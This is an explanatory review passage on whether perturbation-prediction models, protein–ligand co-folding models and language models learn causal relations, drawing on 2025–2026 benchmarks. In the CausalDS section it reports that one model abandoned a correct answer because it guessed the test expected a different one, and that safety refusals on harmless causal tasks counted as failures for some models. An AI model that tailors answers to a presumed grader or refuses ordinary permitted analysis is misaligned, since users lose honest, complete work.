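Li and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. Biologists often care most about which genes change significantly, and the team measured the share of the 100 most affected genes that each method identified. One deep model, PerturbNet, averaged 0.56 on genes not perturbed in the training data, while most other methods did badly on several datasets. PerturbNet generates a population of perturbed cells instead of one average profile, which preserves the variation between cells that tests for significant changes rely on.

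However, this supports using a suitable network design more than it supports pretraining on atlases. Li and colleagues did not class PerturbNet as a foundation model. The two models they did class as foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, made predictions that varied too little after fine-tuning, and scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average the longer it trained. Beating an "uninformative" baseline is also easier than beating the linear models. In a 2026 review, Ahlmann-Eltze, who also led the critical benchmark, and colleagues cite three studies that looked for metrics on which foundation models do better, and conclude that "the jury is still out".

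Newer models do not always do better when scored on the changes they predict, either. *The Delta Gap* (2026) scored models this way on a large gene-silencing dataset, and a simple linear baseline beat every deep model. The best deep model listed, a simplified *flow-matching* model, reached a correlation of 0.207, while GEARS reached only 0.076. Both got the direction of change right about 52% to 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

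The same study tested a lookup method, which predicts the response to a new perturbation from the measured responses to similar ones. It scored 0.211, but would have scored 0.592 if the most similar perturbations had been chosen using the true answers. The training data therefore contained much more useful information than the method extracted, and the hard part was identifying which known perturbations a new one resembles.

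*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) points out that results are hard to compare between papers because some studies apply the same metrics to all genes and others to only the top 20, 50 or 100. A language model tested on a gene that responds to nine out of ten perturbations can be right 90% of the time by always answering "yes". *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) therefore also scores each gene separately, so that a model must distinguish the perturbations that affect the gene from those that don't.

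### New genes, new combinations and new cell types

Predicting the effect of changing a gene is harder when the training data include no perturbation of that gene, because the model has to infer the effect from information about related genes. GEARS gets this information from a catalogue of gene functions, and foundation models are supposed to get it from pretraining. Predicting the average response has been a strong competitor even here, where pretraining ought to help most.

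Li and colleagues grouped combined perturbations by whether the training data included both, one or neither of the single perturbations. Most methods predicted activity levels better when the data included more of them. When it included at least one, the additive and linear baselines often beat the complex models. The case with neither is the hardest because a model must predict two unknown effects and any interaction between them. Fine-tuned foundation models also underestimated synergy, which matters if the purpose is to find two drugs that work unusually well together.

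The third problem is to predict what a perturbation with known effects will do in a new type of cell. None of the six deep models that Li and colleagues tested did this consistently well, and all were poor at identifying the genes that change. Effects generally transferred more easily between similar cell types, but there were exceptions. The response of immune cells to a bacterial molecule transferred well even between species, because evolution has conserved it. In one set of drug experiments, transfer was poor even though the cell types were similar. A model can't distinguish these cases if its only information is how similar the cells were before treatment.

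Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, asked what a deep model adds to the simplest way of transferring a response. Their formula for the average activity of treated cells is

$$\hat\mu = \mu_0 + s\,\delta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the activity of untreated cells of the new type, δ is the change seen in other cell types and s is a factor for how strongly the new type responds. With s = 1, this is plain copying.

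They first tried it on blood cells treated with interferon, a protein that switches on defences against viruses. Copying gave an R² of 0.810 on the 100 most responsive genes. Some cell types respond more strongly than others, and the activity of their interferon-related genes before treatment indicates which. Using that activity to set s raised the R² to 0.872, level with a deep model called scGen. The complete method also gives similar cell types more weight in δ and adjusts the variation between cells. Across four datasets, it was significantly better than scGen on eight of nine metrics.

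These results concern small deep models and one treatment at a time, so they don't rule out that a large foundation model would do better. None of the methods, including the simple one, produced realistic cells. A classifier could tell the generated cells from real ones almost perfectly.

### State and the Virtual Cell Challenge

If models lack data on interventions, the obvious remedy is to train them on much more of it. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has done this with State, a model in two parts. One part learned from 167 million observed cells how to describe a cell. The other learned from more than 100 million perturbed cells in 70 cell lines how perturbations change that description, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026). Arc reports that State predicts responses in new cell types better than every published method.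 A second Arc model, Stack, predicts the effects of perturbations from examples given with the question.

The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition that Arc runs, provides independent evidence. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of how silencing genes would affect human embryonic stem cells, given data on other silenced genes in the same cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports clear progress in telling perturbations apart and in finding the genes that change, but also that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all metrics.

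Teams also adapted their methods to the competition's scoring. Almost all models had a larger average error than the baseline, but the rules did not penalise this, so the top teams concentrated on the other two metrics. One of these measured whether a prediction was closer to the right perturbation than to others. Teams could raise this score by scaling up their predictions, and the third-placed team scaled its predictions for this reason. The winners, from the company BioMap, found that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three metrics, so they gave their network simple statistics as extra inputs, such as how often each gene changes.

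The 2026 competition was about new cell types. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the task: teams received measurements of unaltered cells from unfamiliar cell lines, plus a list of genes, and had to predict the result of silencing each gene. They could train on any other data, and a panel of six metrics decided the ranking. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the outcome, gives these scores for the top three:

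| Team | Score | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own perturbation data from over 200 cell lines, combined statistically |
| FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public perturbation datasets, no pretrained foundation model |
| X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | A foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, combined with measured responses |

Of the 300 genes on the list, 298 had already appeared in experiments on two other cell lines. All of the top five teams started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. Even X-team did not rely on its foundation model alone.

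Illumina's lead of 0.105 was about five times the gap between second and seventh place. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which supplied the data, in the headline of its announcement. That is plausible, given how much perturbation data helped in the earlier benchmarks. But Illumina also had its own way of weighting conflicting experiments, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from the data and how much from the method.

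Arc measured how similarly different cell lines responded when the same gene was silenced. The similarity was 0.55 in the real responses and between 0.77 and 0.89 in the predictions of the ten leading models. The models had learned what cells have in common much better than how they differ. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models so far add little to a direct measurement in another cell line.

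They also predicted too many effects. DeepTech深科技 reports that silencing a gene typically caused a significant change in 22 to 44 others, whereas Illumina's model predicted about 500 and X-team's between 122 and 136. Scores were lowest on U-87MG, a line of brain tumour cells in which silencing one gene typically changed 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines of the final test. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, strong responses were easier to predict than weak ones when the new perturbation was in a familiar type of cell. U-87MG may have been harder to predict because its responses were different from those in the cells that the teams had borrowed from, and not just stronger.

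## Have protein structure models learned the physics of binding?

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a hollow on its surface called a pocket. Chemists know the physics of binding well, unlike the workings of a whole cell. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds form between certain atoms, and two atoms can't occupy the same space. If bulky side groups fill the pocket, the molecule no longer fits, so a model that has learned the physics should place it elsewhere.

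### From sequence to complex

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each with a side chain of its own size and charge. AlphaFold 2 predicts how the chain folds. AlphaFold 3 and similar models also predict where a small molecule, the *ligand*, sits, so chemists call them *co-folding* models. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes their two stages. A large network first turns the input into a table of how every pair of building blocks relates. A smaller network then moves randomly scattered atoms step by step into a structure that fits the table.

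The input is the protein's sequence, the ligand's chemical structure and usually an *alignment*, a list of related proteins from other organisms. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, as Cai and colleagues explain, so the alignment contains clues to the protein's shape. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, credit these clues with AlphaFold 2's success on proteins unlike any whose structure was known. The models have no comparable source of clues for drug-like molecules, so most of what they learn about binding has to come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

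The usual score for a predicted ligand position, or *pose*, is the root-mean-square deviation,

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat r_i - r_i\rVert^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the measured position of atom i, $\hat r_i$ is its predicted position once the two proteins are lined up, and n is the number of atoms in the ligand. A pose counts as correct below 2 ångströms (Å), which is a little more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

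AlphaFold 3 scores very high by this measure. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that it got about 81% of poses right on the popular PoseBusters benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When the pocket was specified, its score rose above 93%, compared with about 60% for a conventional *docking* program, which uses approximate physics to fit the ligand into a given protein structure.

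But these scores are hard to interpret, because a model could do well by copying structures from its training data. Developers usually train on structures published before a certain date and test on later ones, but crystallographers often publish structures almost identical to earlier ones, as the computational chemist Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*.

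### Test cases sorted by similarity

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to measure how much resemblance to the training data matters. It contains 2,600 complexes published after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. The researchers scored each complex from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the closest match in the training data. If 80% of the new pocket lines up with the old one, and the two ligand poses overlap by half in shape and chemical features, the score is 40. On this scale, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes score above 50.

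A prediction counted as a success only if it got both the pose and the distances between ligand and protein right. The success rate fell almost linearly as similarity decreased. Walters notes that below a similarity of about 80, it drops noticeably below the 80–90% that most co-folding papers report. On the low-similarity cases, Jang and colleagues measured success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3 and 21.1% for a newer version of Protenix. The models did better on ligands that are common in the archive, such as those resembling the cell's own helper molecules. Without those common ligands, the success rate in the lowest-similarity group was only about 20%, a figure the company Apheris read from the published graph in *Co-Folding AI*.

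A decline like this doesn't prove copying, because unfamiliar complexes might simply be harder. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this by docking each ligand back into the measured structure of its own protein. Docking worked about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were no harder physically. The models usually found the right pocket and predicted its overall shape well, and their main difficulty was placing an unfamiliar ligand in it. Small errors in the pocket also mattered, since docking into AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins worked less well at low similarity.

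The researchers also tried deliberate copying as a baseline. They took the most similar training complex, laid the new ligand over the old one and adjusted the atoms to remove collisions. For familiar cases this came close to AlphaFold 3 on RMSD, though not on the stricter criterion. (The baseline had help, because the researchers used the true answer to choose which complex to copy.)

Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1. As a result, more test cases resembled its training data, but it was no better than Boltz-1 at a given level of similarity to that data.

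Resemblance to training data can also inflate the apparent accuracy of predictions of how *strongly* a ligand binds. In *MIRAGE* (2026), co-folding models' predictions correlated at 0.588 with measured strengths, hardly better than the 0.564 from predicting the protein family's average. A simple model given no information about the ligand scored 0.637 to 0.653, but its score fell to between 0.248 and 0.330 when the test proteins came from families it had not seen.

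### What happens when the pocket changes

Masters and colleagues tested more directly whether the models had learned the physics by altering the binding pocket. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, which cells use to carry energy. They selected the 11 amino acids whose side chains come closest to ATP and replaced them in three ways: with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily; and with amino acids as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity. They then ran four co-folding models on the altered sequences and used physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

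| Pocket | ATP in the pocket, by simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All close to the measured pose (RMSD 0.2 to 2.2 Å) |
| All glycine | 42% | All kept ATP in much the same pose |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom kept ATP entirely inside; the others still favoured the old site |
| Opposite properties | 0% | All kept ATP in the pocket |

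The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, since ATP also stayed in the pocket 42% of the time in the simulations. The other two rows are much stronger evidence against the models, because several of those predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible regardless of whether the simulations are right.

CDK2 with ATP was in the training data. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not in the training data, the signalling protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 still placed the inhibitor close to its original pose after all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom did not predict the right pose even for the unaltered protein.

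They also altered the binding pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among its confident predictions, 78% were correct for the unaltered protein, and 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original pose after an alteration. So the alterations did change some of AlphaFold 3's predictions, but most of the poses it had right stayed the same.

The alignment may be partly responsible. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects the search for related proteins, so the model probably receives the same alignment as before, and Masters and colleagues think this leads it to the same answer. In *MIRAGE*, adding an alignment raised Boltz-2's success on unfamiliar protein families from 2% to 46%, but success on familiar families was 66% with or without one. For a protein as well studied as CDK2, the network may therefore have stored enough to return the usual pose without the alignment.

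The design of the test can explain some of these errors. No natural protein has 11 such changes at once, and nobody has made these proteins to see whether they fold. The models also learned from complexes in which the ligand was bound, and they must output a position for it even if it would not bind. This explains a misplaced ligand better than it explains overlapping atoms.

Natural mutations are a fairer test, and the results are mixed. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured changes in shape after single mutations. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with strong effects. *BoltzOmics* tested how well Boltz-2 predicts drug binding to variants of four human proteins. Boltz-2 outperformed three docking programs, with a correlation of about 0.48 to 0.60 between predictions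 and measurements, compared with 0.36 to 0.40. But it was less accurate on the variants than on the unmutated proteins, where the correlation was about 0.75. Some of the correlation on the variants may also come from distinguishing drugs that bind strongly from those that bind weakly, which a model can do without accounting for the mutation.

### Proteins with more than one shape

A few proteins can switch between two distinct folds. They are a good test for memorisation because both folds have the same sequence, so a model can't determine from the sequence alone which one to return. Masters and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AlphaFold's predictions of the alternative folds come from memorised structures.

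Smaller changes of shape are also hard to predict. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) studied Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. In 20 of their measured structures, a loop next to the pocket had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. In 19 others, part of the protein's backbone was twisted, and AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists, along with eight that were not there. Kim and colleagues caution that the crystals may have helped to hold some of these shapes in place.

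### New molecules in a familiar pocket

The same study is also the best independent evidence in the models' favour. Kim and colleagues had 551 unpublished experimental structures of ligands bound to Mac1, 489 of them good enough for scoring. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 got about 70% of the poses right, Boltz-2 got 53% and a docking program got 40%. AlphaFold 3's errors were no larger for ligands unlike the Mac1 ligands in its training data, and it placed some with quite different chemical skeletons to within 1 Å.

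The two studies measured similarity differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict Runs N' Poses. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical formulas, and Škrinjar and colleagues had found that such comparisons miss ligands whose formulas differ but which bind in nearly the same pose. The pocket was also familiar, since up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 ligands were already in public databases. The result still shows that the models can place new molecules in a familiar pocket, which is most of what a chemist needs when improving a drug candidate step by step.

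Finding a drug requires telling molecules that bind from those that don't. Kim and colleagues compared methods on this task using molecules that docking had selected for three other proteins and that laboratories had already tested. The figures below give the chance that each method scores a random binder above a random non-binder, so guessing would give 50%.

| Protein | Molecules tested | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
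|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

AlphaFold 3's score measures its confidence in the pose and wasn't designed to predict binding strength, whereas Boltz-2 has a separate component for that. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to both models, because the molecules were selected by docking. Even so, docking did about as well as Boltz-2 overall and is roughly 10,000 times faster.

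Walters uses co-folding to generate hypotheses. Many experiments can show that a compound binds, but few apart from X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy show where. A predicted pose suggests which amino acid to mutate to test where the compound binds, and a wrong prediction wastes one experiment.

### Have the models of 2026 improved?

Newer models are slightly more accurate on ordinary test cases. Jang and colleagues ran several models on 526 protein–ligand contacts from a benchmark called FoldBench. AlphaFold 3 predicted 61.2% correctly, and ESMFold2, a 2026 model, predicted 64.3%. When they converted the internal tables of four models to a common format and averaged them, ESMFold2's success rate rose to 67.7%. On the low-similarity cases from Runs N' Poses, however, this combination scored 28.9%, the same as AlphaFold 3 alone.

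The largest reported gain comes from a developer's test of its own system. Genesis Molecular AI (2026) reports in *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* that its Pearl system succeeded on 78% of 802 complexes of one viral enzyme. The data come from OpenBind, a public project that measures structures for training and testing such models, but Genesis ran Pearl itself. The test is demanding because a loop has to move by about 4 Å before any of the ligands fits, and public databases contain few structures of the enzyme. But the 78% figure counts a complex as solved if any of 25 attempts is right. With a single attempt, which is closer to what a user needs, the success rate is 55%. Walters reports in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that an earlier version of Pearl lost much of its accuracy on the unfamiliar cases in Runs N' Poses.

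### What memory leaves unexplained

Memory of similar complexes accounts for the decline in Runs N' Poses, the success of plain copying and the ATP that stays in a ruined pocket. But the models don't always get a known case right, as they should if they simply looked up the closest one. Walters describes a study by Nittinger and colleagues of 16 proteins that have both a main pocket and a second one. Measured structures with a ligand in each pocket were probably in the training data, yet the models often put the second pocket's ligand into the main one. This may be because the archive contains so many more structures with a ligand in the main pocket that the common pattern overrode the specific example.

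Masters and colleagues also found no link between the number of training examples for a protein and how strongly AlphaFold 3's predictions were biased toward the original pose. This is some evidence against the view that repetition alone causes the problem.

The models do respond to some physics. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, simulations predicted that the modified ligand would not bind to CDK2 in its usual pose. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 pushed the ligand partly out, but only at the highest charge, while the other two models barely moved it. Another test blocked glucose's hydrogen bonds one at a time by attaching small methyl groups. In the simulations, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. Chai-1 expelled it after the first methyl group, which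 Masters and colleagues count in its favour, although that was too early by their own simulations.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the models learn specific patterns of interaction, which fits the evidence better than pure memorization or general physics. For example, a model may have learned that a certain ring usually lies flat against a certain side chain. It could reuse that pattern for a new molecule in a known pocket, and might also apply it in a damaged pocket if the rest of the protein still resembled its training data. To test this idea, measured structures of the same ligand bound to a protein with and without a mutation that changes how the ligand binds would be more useful than another benchmark of intact pockets.

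## How well do language models answer causal questions?

People ask language models causal questions in plain language, often with data attached. For example, they might ask whether a new fertiliser raised the yield or whether better farms were more likely to buy it. A model trained on enough agronomy texts may repeat an answer from them, and on the "causal parrot" view, that is all it can do. A fair test therefore describes an invented system, supplies the evidence and poses a question that no textbook covers.

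### From word problems to data analysis

Two 2023 benchmarks by Zhijing Jin and colleagues served as models for later ones. Each CLadder item pairs a short story with a question from one of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. A story might describe a group of patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, where severity affects both who gets a drug and who recovers. With the drug, 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones recover, compared with 80% and 30% without it. The question is whether giving everyone the drug would help. It would, because the back-door formula gives a recovery rate of 70% if everyone takes the drug and 55% if nobody does.

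Corr2Cause tests causal reasoning with abstract variables instead of a story. For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C, A and B are independent, and no other variables are involved. Then A must cause C, because in any other arrangement A and B would correlate too. The 17 language models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped, but the fine-tuned models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

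Word problems leave out much of what makes causal analysis hard. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) point out in *CausalDS* that every CLadder question has an answer and that the prompt supplies the probabilities needed to compute it. Later benchmarks are closer to real work. CauSciBench gives an agent synthetic tasks as well as tasks from research papers and textbooks. The agent has to choose a statistical method, implement it in Python and report the size of an effect. CausalPitfalls tests whether models are misled by well-known statistical problems such as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses within every subgroup.

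Tasks taken from published studies, however, rarely test whether a model can recognize a question that the data can't answer, because researchers seldom publish such questions. In the real-study collections that Leban and colleagues drew on, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, so a model that always answered as if the effect were identifiable would almost never lose points for it. Another drawback is that the model's training data may include the studies.

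### An exam with a hidden answer key

CausalDS avoids both problems by using invented stories and data. A program draws a causal diagram, and a language model names the variables and writes a story to match. The program also turns the diagram into a structural causal model and uses its equations to generate a table of data. The model under test receives the story and the table, but not the diagram or the equations. It can write and run code but has no internet access. Because the researchers have the equations, they know which questions have an answer and what the answer is.

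The tasks cover all three of Pearl's levels. At the association level, a model might predict an outcome from the other columns. At the intervention level, it estimates the average effect of a treatment on the whole population. At the counterfactual level, it estimates the treatment's effect on those who received it, or how much of the effect passed through an intermediate variable.

In the harder versions, noisy measurements replace the table's columns for some important variables. The true values are available for only a small share of the rows, as little as 4%. This makes effects harder to estimate but doesn't change which effects are identifiable.

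Twelve models each took two exams three times: a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks, with a mix based partly on published causal studies, and a hard exam of 200. Seventeen of the realistic tasks asked for the causal diagram described in a story, and the models got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six misses were safety refusals. The high score is less impressive because other language models had checked that each story mentioned every link in its diagram.

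The models differed much more in judging whether an effect was identifiable. These are the results for nine of them on the realistic exam, for tasks marked simply right or wrong:

| Model | All such tasks | Questions with an answer | Decisions to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 100% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 88.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 96.3% | 59.2% |
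| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 96.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 82.5% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 96.3% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 88.5% | 29.1% |

The last column covers the questions that had no answer, plus any others that a model wrongly declined. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on both kinds of question. Several other models answered nearly every identifiable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. (Fable 5.1's scores also suffered from safety refusals, which counted as failures.)

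Only 16 of the realistic tasks had no answer, so each one accounts for about six percentage points in the last column. The hard exam had 56 such tasks, and some models' results were different there. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 99.4% of cases, Fable 5.1 in 84% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 83%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 were just below 50%.

Some models also gave inconsistent answers across attempts. Five of the realistic tasks asked directly about identification and had no answer. Qwen 3.6 35B, a small model, correctly responded that there was no answer at least once in three attempts at each task, but did so in all three attempts for only one task.

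### The irrigation subsidy

One of the invented scenes shows the most common mistake. Farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating. They irrigate a field only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion by loosening the topsoil, but permeable ground erodes less because water sinks in instead of running off. Nobody has measured the permeability, so it is a hidden confounder.

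Models were asked which variables an analyst must *not* adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. They could list variables, answer that the effect is identifiable but not by adjustment, or answer, correctly, that it is not identifiable.

The subsidy makes the second answer tempting, because it is an *instrument*: it affects the treatment, has nothing to do with the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Some made-up numbers show how far an instrument can get us. Suppose that half of the fields are permeable, and that a random half of each type get the subsidy. Erosion, in tonnes per hectare, is then:

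| | Permeable fields | Impermeable fields | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 2 (not irrigated) | 6 (not irrigated) | 4 |
| Subsidy | 5 (irrigated) | 6 (not irrigated) | 5.5 |

An analyst who can't see the soil type can still work with the averages. The subsidy raised erosion by 1.5 tonnes and the share of irrigated fields from zero to a half, so the effect per irrigated field is

$$\frac{5.5 - 4}{0.5 - 0} = 3.$$

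That is the right effect for permeable fields, the only ones where the subsidy changed anything. Simply comparing irrigated fields with all the others would have given only a third of a tonne. But nobody ever irrigates the impermeable fields, so the records don't show what irrigation would do there. The data would be the same whether it added 9 tonnes on those fields, making the average effect over all fields 6 tonnes, or added nothing, making the average 1.5.

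Seven of the twelve models incorrectly answered in all three attempts that the effect was identifiable. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. The written reasoning led to the error in several ways. Claude Opus 4.8 relied on the assumption that the causes of erosion simply add up, which isn't stated in the story and which no data in the task could confirm. Kimi K2.6 correctly derived that the instrument gives the effect only for fields that respond to it, but then dropped that answer because "the question likely comes from a course or dataset" with a different expected answer. Gemini started with the same wrong claim as the others, but changed its answer after recognizing that a rule requiring both a subsidy and permeable soil contradicts simple addition.

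Across both exams, the models wrongly claimed 796 times that an effect was identifiable, and 502 of those errors occurred in scenes built around an instrument. In another type of unanswerable scene, where a hidden confounder shows up only through two related variables, ten of the twelve models abstained correctly more than 92% of the time.

Economists often combine an instrument with an extra assumption, such as that the effect is the same everywhere, but CausalDS gives no credit for this or for reporting a range of possible effects. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a different convention rather than a lack of understanding. This explanation is less plausible for another scene with an instrument, where the task was to estimate the effect or decline. Opus 4.8 wrote that the effect was not identifiable without further assumptions, then estimated it anyway from an instrument that explained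 0.6% of the variation in the treatment. Such an estimate divides by the instrument's influence on the treatment, so when that influence is close to zero, small errors in estimating it can change the result enormously.

### Declining a question that has an answer

Models also make the opposite mistake, mostly in *front-door* systems. In the textbook example, smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and an unknown gene may affect both smoking and cancer. The gene is a hidden confounder, yet the effect of smoking is identifiable. Comparing smokers with non-smokers gives the effect of smoking on tar, because the gene influences tar only by way of smoking. Comparing people with the same smoking habits but different amounts of tar gives the effect of tar on cancer. The front-door formula joins the two steps:

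$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x'),$$

where x is smoking, m is tar and y is cancer, and x′ runs over the possible smoking habits.

Models that wrongly abstained tended to detect the hidden common cause and stop there. Leban and colleagues also gave two models the same ten problems with clean, noisy and very noisy data. Kimi K2.6 estimated both front-door effects in this set from the clean and the noisy data, but classified them as unidentifiable when the data were very noisy. The extra noise did not affect whether the effects were identifiable, so the model seems to have treated effects that were harder to estimate as impossible to estimate.

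### Intervals that are too narrow

For an identifiable effect, the models often had to give a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Over both exams, their intervals for causal effects contained the true value only 39% of the time. The figure was 79% with clean data and 29% with the noisiest. In nearly three quarters of the misses, the estimate was reasonably close and the only problem was that the interval was too narrow. The typical interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value.

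This is probably because nearly all of the unsuccessful analyses used standard formulas or resampling. These methods mainly measure random variation from sampling, and capture little of the error that comes from reconstructing a variable from poor measurements or assuming the wrong shape for a relationship.

In one front-door task with noisy data, the true effect was −0.121. Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". The seven other leading models gave much the same answer in every attempt, because the noise had weakened the relationship in the data that they all relied on. Comparing several models' answers would therefore have made the wrong answer look more certain to a user.

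In the other task, almost everyone with a low value of the confounder had received the treatment, and almost nobody with a high value had. The estimate therefore depended on how an analyst extended the curves into regions with no data. In three attempts, Opus 4.8 estimated the effect at roughly 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82, while the true value was 0.42. Because these estimates differed so much, repeating the analysis would have exposed the problem in this task.

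The models that are best at identification are not always the best at estimation. GPT-6 Astra did best at judging identifiability on the hard exam but came fourth overall, mainly because of its weaker intervals. GLM 5.3, whose weights are public, came first with better estimates and intervals. It also used about a million tokens per task, more than 60 times as many as Astra.

### Other worlds and moving objects

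CausalDS tests models on counterfactual questions that have exact answers, but most everyday counterfactual questions don't have one. For example, nobody has equations for working out what the world would be like if smartphones had never caught on. A test on such questions therefore has to grade the explanation instead of the conclusion.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 questions of this kind from online forums and popular science sites. A language model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into claims and causal links and checked whether the text of the answer supported each link. It also graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as mechanisms that a good answer should mention. The final score is the average of the two:

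| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 |

The most common fault in weak answers, those scoring below 60, was a causal gap, where the answer stated a consequence without the steps leading to it. Depending on the model, 49% to 70% of weak answers had one. Another fault was drifting from the premise, which occurred in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'.

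Wang and colleagues describe these results as a breakdown of counterfactual reasoning, which is a strong term given the evidence. The check on causal links tests only whether an answer supports its own claims, so it can pass a false answer that is well argued and fail a correct one that is brief. A score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that 64.6% of the answers were right. The scores still agree fairly well with human grades, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

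The same kind of model scores very high on simpler questions. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports such scores on CRASS, a benchmark whose questions typically give one premise and ask what would have happened without it. The survey warns against reading much into these results, because real cases involve long documents, several interacting events and unobserved factors. Models that were accurate on short passages with a simple cause and effect did much worse on CRAB, a benchmark that required them to judge how strongly each of several causes had contributed to an event.

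Questions about images and videos are harder because the model must also perceive the scene correctly. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalPhys, a set of 3,062 such questions. They cover, for instance, whether two objects will collide, how a scene would look from another viewpoint or which tool would achieve a goal. Experts drew a causal diagram for every question, and a judge model counts how many of the diagram's links appear in the tested model's explanation. The researchers report that leading models often gave plausible but wrong answers and were particularly weak on physical relations. Fine-tuning on explanations based on the diagrams improved accuracy. The researchers class choosing an action to reach a goal as counterfactual, but this choice concerns the future, so it fits better at Pearl's level of intervention.

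### Recall or reasoning?

Invented data make it hard for a model to recall an answer, but a familiar-sounding story can still suggest one. Leban and colleagues tested this by telling each of ten problems as four different stories with the same diagram, numbers and correct answer. If a model relies on the diagram and numbers, the story should not change its answer.

Changing the story mostly didn't change Kimi K2.6's results. On the problems that called for a number, its estimates usually agreed across all four stories to ten digits or more, and its results changed substantially on only one of the ten problems. Qwen 3.6 35B's results changed substantially on three. In one of these, the effect was not identifiable, and Qwen answered correctly for three of the stories. The fourth story was about rainfall that researchers could observe only through gauges and satellites. Qwen treated the two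 measurements as a way around the hidden confounder and classified the effect as identifiable. A real statistical technique uses pairs of measurements in this way, but it needs further assumptions, which Qwen neither stated nor checked.

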